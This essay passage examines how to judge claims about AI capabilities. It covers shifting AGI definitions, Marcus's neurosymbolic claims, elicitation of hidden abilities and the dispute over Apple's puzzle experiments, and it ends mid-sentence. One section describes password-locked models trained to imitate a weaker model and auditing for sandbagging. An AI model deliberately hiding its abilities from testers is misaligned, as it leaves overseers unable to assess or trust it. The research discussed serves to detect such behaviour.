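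Other critics think the question is ill-formed. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so placing systems on a single scale is misleading. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ too much for "the level of a human" to mean anything definite. This reply rests on a long-standing disagreement. Chollet mentions that when two dozen prominent psychologists tried to define intelligence in 1986, their answers diverged. But anyone who accepts the reply must stop claiming either that machines are really intelligent or that they aren't, and discuss particular abilities instead.

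### When a test was only a proxy

Hofstadter's remark about flying suggests a defence of changing the standard. Chess was a proxy for intelligence, which people couldn't measure directly. Chollet explains why the proxy worked for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it, using a general ability that would also help with other things. Engineers can instead build the skill into a machine or train the machine on huge amounts of data. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already argued that AI systems solve their tasks "without featuring intelligence".

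Suppose that a generally intelligent machine would beat the chess champion with probability 0.9 and lose with probability 0.1, and that a program built only for chess would do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for either result, so neither a win nor a loss is evidence about whether a machine is generally intelligent. Anyone who dismisses a machine's win on these grounds must also withdraw earlier arguments that machines lacked intelligence because they played chess badly.

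The defence that a machine took a shortcut becomes testable when someone says what else the machine should be unable to do. If Deep Blue won at chess without general intelligence, it should have been useless at other games, and it could not play draughts. Enthusiasts who saw its victory as a step towards a thinking machine were placing narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, which *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists among the fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. But a language model can converse, write programs and prove theorems, so a sceptic who says that it too took a shortcut has to identify a task on which the shortcut will fail.

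In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay that uses Lakatos's idea of progressive research to judge changes of standard, recounts what followed. The best models at the time scored around 5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version appeared in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human scores. A third version, released in March 2026, requires systems to explore an interactive environment and work out its goals. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it.

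The essay defends these revisions because each version specifies in advance what success would look like. Each version does, but Chollet could still keep replacing the test forever, just as an enthusiast can always appeal to the next larger model. In December 2024 he set a stopping point by saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also gave o3 credit for adapting to tasks it had not seen before, as he had to after claiming in 2019 that the puzzles could measure a human-like form of general intelligence.

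### Classes of problems and single examples

Critics can also say they predicted trouble with a class of problems, not with particular examples. In 2020 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Later models do better with that story, but Marcus's defenders say the story was only an example of poor reasoning about the physical world. That reply is reasonable because developers may train models on published failures without fixing the underlying weakness.

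To test it, the critic has to describe the class clearly enough for others to write new examples. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader cited the statistician Gary Smith, who asks models to draw a possum with several body parts labelled. They draw the possum well but attach the labels almost at random, so that "ear" may point to a foot. The reader thought this happened because models know text and not the world. Another reader called it an engineering problem and expected models to succeed within one to three years.

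To find out whether developers had fixed the whole class of mistakes or only the example, testers could ask each new generation of models for labelled pictures that nobody had published as a test, such as bicycles, beetles and kettles. The critic would be right that developers had fixed only the example if models learned to label possums but still mislabelled kettles, and wrong about the class if mistakes on the new pictures became rare too. A class as vague as "reasoning" can't be tested this way, because the critic can decide after seeing an answer whether the question required reasoning.

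### Did Claude Code vindicate Gary Marcus?

Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus has argued for what he now calls neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. Symbolic programs follow explicit rules, as a calculator does. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, a language model in a harness that lets it edit files and run programs. In his April 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says that Claude Code's leaked source code proves him right. One component has 3,167 lines and 486 points where the program chooses between branches. He concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. On X, he counted 53 symbolic tools in Claude Code and said it was categorically not a victory for pure language models. In May, Marcus (2026) called the use of harnesses and such tools "absolute vindication"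 of what he had argued for 30 years.

Marcus's earlier statements support part of this. In a 2018 paper he said that researchers should not abandon deep learning but treat it as one tool among many, so he did not invent the case for hybrids after the event. But in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he also said that generative AI "will soon flame out", though it would not disappear completely. Less than two years later he was praising Claude Code, which has a generative model at its centre. In June 2025 he wrote that language models would be useful for at least a decade but were not a direct route to AGI, a passage he repeats in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Claude Code's success is compatible with that claim, and he says that Claude Code is not AGI.

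Critics reply that Marcus's category is too wide. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of a similar essay of his, one commenter says that if letting a model run Python counts as a win for him, the major companies have been "winning" since 2022. Others say that the harness only organises the work, while the model writes the programs. Almost all software contains if-then rules, including the software that displays a chatbot's replies.

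To test whether an agent's symbolic parts make it better, researchers can change the tools and the model separately. The experiments with rare programming languages came close to this. Agents did much worse when they could not use Python to generate their code, which supports Marcus. But with Python allowed, GPT-5.4 still did far better than Kimi K2.5, so the choice of model mattered at least as much. A robotics study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues supports Marcus more clearly. On a stacking puzzle with three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed completely. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose.

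Marcus's general claim has content, because other experts disagree with it. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who thinks that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". A language model that reasoned as well as hybrid systems without symbolic help would be evidence against Marcus, and something like this has happened. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which combine neural networks with symbolic proof software, reached the silver-medal standard. Marcus counts both as neurosymbolic. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without proof software.

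Marcus could reply that the companies may have used conventional programs to run many attempts and choose the best. But if that makes a system neurosymbolic, no working language model is purely neural, and no result could have counted against him. He could avoid this problem by naming the kinds of reasoning that need a symbolic program and accepting that he was wrong if a model does that reasoning well without one.

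### Definitions that present systems already meet

Enthusiasts can also avoid failure by lowering the standard. According to *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), early machine translation researchers measured success by how far a program fell short of complete accuracy, because they had intelligence gathering in mind and a mistranslation might cause a political crisis. By 2017, machine translation was mainly used to give web users the gist of a page. Researchers openly called this "gist translation", and it was useful, but it did not meet the original goal.

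The definition of AGI has also become more convenient for the companies that build AI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and has compared Claude's programming with that of the company's top engineers. Skill at programming alone would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. An outside panel is a useful safeguard if it settles its criteria before it sees the system.

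Chen and colleagues face a similar objection. They begin with a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that their own definition refers to humans, and that controlling a body may be a cognitive task. They could answer that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, but they should have said which tasks count before assessing the models.

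Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of replacing AGI's original meaning, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But that definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no threshold, so it cannot show that present models fall short of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to definitions based on economically useful work. But both sides can cite an old definition that suits them, since the physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in 1997, had already mentioned systems usable in industrial and military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

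*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how the choice of definition affects the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning did not, and economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may have changed. The paper also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from a favourable verdict and who may revise it.

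### A rule for both sides

Changing the standard for intelligence is legitimate if the reason for the change was available before the result, and if the new standard could prove its proposer wrong. An enthusiast therefore needs a standard that present systems might not meet, and a sceptic needs one that a machine could meet. Dated statements are the best evidence that a reason was available, though an argument that nobody had written down may still be good. People who learn the reason from the result, as Hofstadter did from Deep Blue, can also adopt a new standard if they count their old prediction as a failure and don't treat that result as support for the new standard.

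The rule also applies to people who say that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay from October 2026, argues that producing AGI would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model, and that benchmark audits undermine the apparent progress. The mathematical argument comes from an earlier monograph by the same authors, so they did not invent it to explain away the latest scores. To satisfy the other half of the rule, they would have to name something that people can do and no machine ever will, and give up the claim if a machine does it.

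## When can we say that a model cannot do something?

It is hard to show that even one existing model cannot do a task. Gwern Branwen, who experimented with GPT-3 soon after OpenAI announced it in 2020, wrote that sampling (having a model generate text) can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Branwen had often seen people attribute failures to GPT-3 that their own prompts had caused.

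He did not excuse every failure in this way. He traced most of GPT-3's mistakes to four causes: a context window that was too short, a poor prompt, the way the model splits words into tokens, and bad luck in the random sampling of tokens. He considered that language models might never solve a problem only after he had ruled these out. Without that step, the maxim is an escape hatch, because an enthusiast can use it to dismiss any failure.

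### One success and many failures

Branwen's maxim holds because the claim that some prompt works is an existence claim. One success proves it, but there are too many possible prompts for failures to rule it out. GPT-3 used about 50,000 different tokens, which allows roughly 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens each.

A success shows that a model can do something only if the ability came from the model and not from the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, so one lucky answer is not enough. The model possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable,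 but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

Capability can also be a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it as the probability of success within a fixed computing budget. Success is practically impossible below a tiny threshold, and the model is reliable above a higher one. Repeated failures limit how high this probability is likely to be. A model with a 0.3% chance of success on each independent attempt would fail 1,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time. A thousand failures are therefore good evidence that the chance is below 0.3%, but only for the prompt and settings tested.

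### Competence and performance

Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. Following Noam Chomsky, they distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf define the terms without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

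Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unequally. When researchers study people, they accept that someone can succeed at a task without the underlying competence, or fail despite having it. With language models, they almost always use the distinction to discount successes and hardly ever to excuse failures. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers are overcorrecting out of a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human qualities.

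One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in such sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

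A test may also demand a skill that it is not meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two tests of whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One asks the model whether "every child has studied" is a better sentence than "every child have studied", and the other checks whether the model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, because judging grammar explicitly is a separate skill from following it.

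Someone who claims that a model is competent under "ideal conditions" could dismiss any failure by replying that the conditions were not ideal. Taylor Webb and colleagues avoided this in a dispute about analogies. They had reported that models could solve letter puzzles, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABD. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly. If that was the obstacle, a model with a tool for counting should be able to solve them. Webb's team let a model write and run code, and reported that it could then solve the shuffled puzzles too. A sceptic can still object that people manage without the tool, but the dispute is now about whether the tool should count rather than what a model can do with it.

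### When the prompt really was the problem

In 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 tasks from a large benchmark on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. In one, Web of Lies, the model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, and must work out whether the last person is truthful. When Google's PaLM model had to answer at once, it scored about 50%, which is chance level, at every size. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, with no further training, the smallest version still scored about 45%, but the largest scored close to 100%. Anyone who had seen only the direct answers would have concluded that PaLM could not do the task and that making it larger did not help.

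Theory explains part of the improvement. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps if it has to answer in a single pass. Writing out the steps gives the model more passes, and it can use the result of one step in the next. The rescue "it needed to reason step by step" therefore has a known mechanism, which we can use to predict which tasks should benefit.

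### A prompt rescue put to the test

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a post by Arram Sabeti, describes a prompt change that had more mixed results. Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they made sense. For example, when he asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, blamed the prompt because it didn't include the option of objecting. He added an instruction to answer nonsense with "yo be real", along with two examples, and GPT-3 began rejecting Lacker's questions.

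Sabeti added more examples to the prompt and tried many more questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. At first it also rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?". Sabeti noticed that both "How" examples in the prompt were nonsense, and adding two sensible ones fixed the mistake. Sabeti then tried eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and Sabeti left these out of the totals.

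The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He predicted that it would therefore reject questions that were odd but meaningful. He told it to say "I don't know" when a question made sense but it lacked the answer, so that he would not mistake ignorance for a judgement that the question was nonsense. GPT-3 did reject some meaningful questions, such as whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also said it did not know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis published every question he tried with this prompt. He concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was certainly not reliable, and warned that his sample was very small.

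The new prompt refuted the claim that GPT-3 could not pick out nonsense at all, but it did not show that GPT-3 could do so reliably. Davis's results do not rule out that another prompt would have worked. After his test, though, anyone who still believed that GPT-3 could reliably pick out nonsense needed to find one.

### How much ten failures should count

In the earlier calculation with two assumptions, one failure lowered *h*, the claim that a model can do a task, from 0.6 to about 0.55 when the prompt had only a 0.2 chance of being adequate. Suppose now that ten different prompts fail. If *h* is true, each had a 0.2 chance of working, independently of the others, so an able model would fail with all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. A model without the ability is certain to fail. The new probability of *h* is

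(0.6 × 0.107) ÷ (0.6 × 0.107 + 0.4) ≈ 0.14

After twenty such failures it would be below 0.02. An enthusiast who says each time that the next prompt will probably work is ignoring the evidence from the earlier failures.

The enthusiast could reply that the attempts were not independent. If all ten prompts demand an immediate answer, they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that an able model needs something that none of the ten prompts provides, such as room to write out its steps. If it does not need this, each prompt has a 0.4 chance of working, so the overall chance for each prompt is still 0.2. An able model now fails with all ten with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10, or about 0.503, and *h* falls only to 0.43. A thousand more prompts of the same kind would leave it there, so ten varied prompts are much better evidence than a thousand rewordings of one.

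Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found an extreme case of attempts failing together. They asked three small models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model evidently held information that sampling did not bring out. It is less clear whether the model knew the answer, since recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it.

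### From one old model to "AI"

Sceptics can make the opposite error by treating one model's failure as a limit of AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked for this pattern in papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They had a language model classify the papers and checked its work against a sample they coded themselves. Of 112,303 records, most published between January 2022 and April 2026, 18,574 qualified. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than the models tested.

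Those models were usually not the best available. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model at the time of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about three-quarters as much. But most papers do not say when the researchers ran their tests, and for those Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This figure does not depend on the assumption, though researchers who record their test dates may also choose models more carefully.

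Undisclosed settings are another problem. Among papers with available full text that tested a model capable of reasoning at length, only 21% disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor, who propose a reporting checklist, imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract states that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract or the news story cannot tell how limited the test was.

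None of this shows that a particular result was wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and the best models might have failed too. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones, so we cannot attribute the lag to sceptics choosing weak models. But using an outdated model weakens a negative conclusion more than a positive one, because an old model's success shows that AI can do the task, while its failure does not show whether newer models can.

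### Ways to bound an ability

Elicitation is the effort that people put into prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap, which can be very large, is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it would do with better elicitation. In 2024 Google researchers built a harness called Naptime that gave language models tools for finding security flaws. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that with this harness, a model that had previously done poorly could exploit 71% of the flaws in a test on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) puts the improvement on that benchmark at up to twentyfold.

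*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. That is true of a limit meant to hold whatever anyone tries. Testers can set a narrower limit if they state beforehand how much effort it covers, for example the hours of expert work, the tools and the number of attempts. How much effort it should cover depends on the risk. Testers need to consider only what people could get out of a model if the worry is criminal misuse, but that is not enough if the worry is a misaligned system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that its testers never found.

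A declared budget means little if nobody can check how testers used it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) outlines how a developer could argue that a model cannot assist in cyberattacks. To allow such checks, it asks testers to document their elicitation and submit the record, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can bring out abilities that prompts miss. In *NeuReasoner* (2026), a structured prompting method did as well in several areas as the reasoning modes developers create by further training, but it was less successful at changing how models handle risk and uncertainty.

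A model may learn a skill from the fine-tuning examples, so success after fine-tuning does not prove that it had the skill before. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to distinguish teaching a model from eliciting what it can already do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers restricted how much of the model the training could change. Training only 5% of the adjustable parameters was enough to make Google's Gemma express emotional distress, a tendency it already had. Making it answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence took at least 25%. If a behaviour appears after training only a small share of the parameters, the model probably had it already. These behaviours are habits, though, and the test may not work as well for difficult skills.

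Testers can also plot success against effort and see whether the curve flattens. If doubling the number of attempts barely raises the score, doubling it again probably won't help much. But a curve can flatten for one kind of effort while another kind would still help. On one set of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the last 200 of 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found, so further sampling looked pointless. Yet for some questions the samples still didn't include the correct answer, which the classifier could recognise. PaLM's scores on Web of Lies were also flat when researchers varied only its size. A claimed limit is more convincing if the curves for attempts, prompts, tools and training have all flattened.

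Only a theoretical argument can rule out every prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal's result does this, given a standard conjecture about computational complexity, but it applies only when a model answers without intermediate steps. A model can solve more kinds of problem as it takes more steps. A cap on the length of a model's answers can also make success impossible with any prompt. This became an issue in the dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments.

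### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers cannot easily tell how good their methods are, because they rarely know which abilities they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Since they could see what the model could do by supplying the password, they knew how much each method had missed.

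Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password. When the task was to explain the mistake in a program, though, models never got back to the level they reached with the password. Demonstrations from a weaker model, however many the researchers used, also left them well short of that level on many tasks.

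The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on programming tasks if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. The results were much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct solution that could be rewarded. If a model is more able than its testers, they may be unable to use either method, because they cannot demonstrate a task they cannot do and may not recognise a correct answer.

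An ability that researchers have locked away may be easier to recover than one hidden for some other reason. In an experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also studied locked models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They found that prompting was unreliable and that training on one correct demonstration restored full performance, but such training sometimes improved ordinary models too.

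### How much effort is enough?

These experiments help testers choose a method, but not decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind admit that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because there will always be some way left to improve a model's performance. They aim to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. Trying harder than any likely attacker would be more cautious, but they think it is probably a poor use of effort, and they leave the right amount open.

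*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as a lower bound on what a model can do and disclose the test conditions. Testers can report negative results the same way, by saying that they did not find the ability with a stated amount of effort under stated conditions, rather than that the model cannot do it. For example, they might say that three engineers spent 200 hours on a named version of a model, gave it a code interpreter and 100 attempts at each problem, fine-tuned it on 500 solved examples, and saw it solve none of 50 new problems.

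Others can test that claim. If a second team repeats the work and the model solves ten of the problems, the first team's result was wrong or depended on something the first team did not report. If the second team succeeds only by adding a better tool, the first team's claim is still true, and both teams have learned what the tool contributes. An enthusiast who thinks the engineers missed something can check the list of what they tried, add to it and rerun the test.

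How useful the result is depends on who is relying on it. A hospital deciding whether its staff can use the model next month may not need to know more, since none of them will spend 200 hours on prompts. A government that fears that a hostile state will use the model to design weapons should want testers to try much harder before it relies on a negative result.

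## What did the dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments settle?

In June 2025, six Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed completely at larger ones. Many sceptics took this as proof that language models cannot reason. Defenders of the models blamed the test, and sceptics replied that the defenders' explanations did not fit the results. Other researchers tested most of those explanations over the following year.

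### Four puzzles of adjustable size

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers on either side of an empty space change places by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
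- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, without changing the rules. To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves *n* − 1 of them aside, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

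Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave most models up to 64,000 tokens and no tools, and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. In a blog post on *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shin (2025) objects that the researchers seem to have drawn the lines between easy, medium and hard after seeing the scores. If so, these categories could not have predicted the results.

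Tower of Hanoi scores collapsed at about eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included a correct algorithm, which surprised the researchers, who had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one. They later got the same result with Checkers Jumping, but that algorithm consisted only of trying possible moves and backtracking, so the model still had to search for the solution.

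### The rescues

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short "Comment" that appeared within days. It offered three main explanations for the low scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text.

One explanation was that the models ran out of room to answer. The first version of the Comment assumed that a model rewrote its whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this. The revised version allows ten tokens a move and puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that. But the Comment keeps its conclusion by suggesting that models stop early because of limits they only perceive. A perceived limit could be anywhere, so unless someone checks what the models wrote, this explanation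 fits a collapse at any number of disks.

Lawrence Chan of METR did check, in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, and found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is good evidence that the model was giving up on the larger puzzles, which explains why it reasoned less about them but not the failures at eight disks.

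The Comment's second explanation was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. No sequence of crossings solves the puzzle with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people, but Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Finally, Lawsen argued that the models could solve Tower of Hanoi and failed only at writing out the moves. When he asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he ran too few trials for a reliable success rate.

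### A joke with some correct arguments

The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said the Comment was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that what he intended as "obvious satire" was apparently indistinguishable from many serious submissions. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it pathetic that people were still circulating the Comment as if it were convincing. Shin had discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers and had to publish a correction, but still thought it made one legitimate point, that a model may stop because of a token limit rather than because it cannot solve the puzzle.

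Six pairs can't cross a river in a boat for three, whatever Lawsen's intentions were. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They explained that larger crossings need a bigger boat, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This understates the problem, because the crossings they dropped had no solution. Some of Apple's critics also judged an argument by its source when they dismissed the original paper because its first author was an intern.

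### Where the failures began

The sceptics' best reply was that the models failed too early for these excuses to explain the failures. Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that eight disks take only 255 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first illegal move with eight disks typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, whereas a model that ran out of tokens would go wrong at the end. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair version can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude's first mistake came at about the fourth.

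Another possible explanation is that small errors add up, but a steady rate of error doesn't fit Claude's results. A steady rate can produce a sudden collapse in scores. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 would solve five disks 73% of the time (0.99^31) but eight disks only 8% of the time (0.99^255). Claude, however, was nearly perfect at five disks. If it solved them 97% of the time, the same rate of error would let it solve eight disks 78% of the time, yet it almost always failed at eight. It must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

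Apple's researchers also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not an accumulation of errors, since the most likely token may be wrong.

### The replication

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., July 2025), a replication by researchers in Spain, tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse, and began to struggle with only four disks. They often made legal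 moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. These results count heavily against output length as the main reason for the collapse.

The River Crossing results favoured the models' defenders. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved even the largest, which had 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, and these have few solutions.

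The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. The success does show that a model can write a long list of correct moves when the pattern is simple.

The replication also doesn't show that impossible puzzles caused all of Apple's low River Crossing scores. The models Apple tested failed a solvable puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two. Gemini had little trouble with boats for two, so this was a weakness of those models and not of reasoning models in general. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models did badly because the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Gemini's success with 100 pairs and a boat for four counts against that explanation, unless the simple method for solving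 such puzzles is common online.

### One move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested whether models failed because they lost track of where the disks were. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, without extended reasoning, a tool that made one move at a time, blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models collapsed at a smaller number of disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and often went round in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which the models collapsed is uncertain, but showing them the position clearly did not stop them from failing.

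A more elaborate harness did. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a separate call to a model for each move, so that it never saw the long history of earlier moves. They also discarded suspicious answers, and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model chooses the right move with probability *p* and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right move wins with probability

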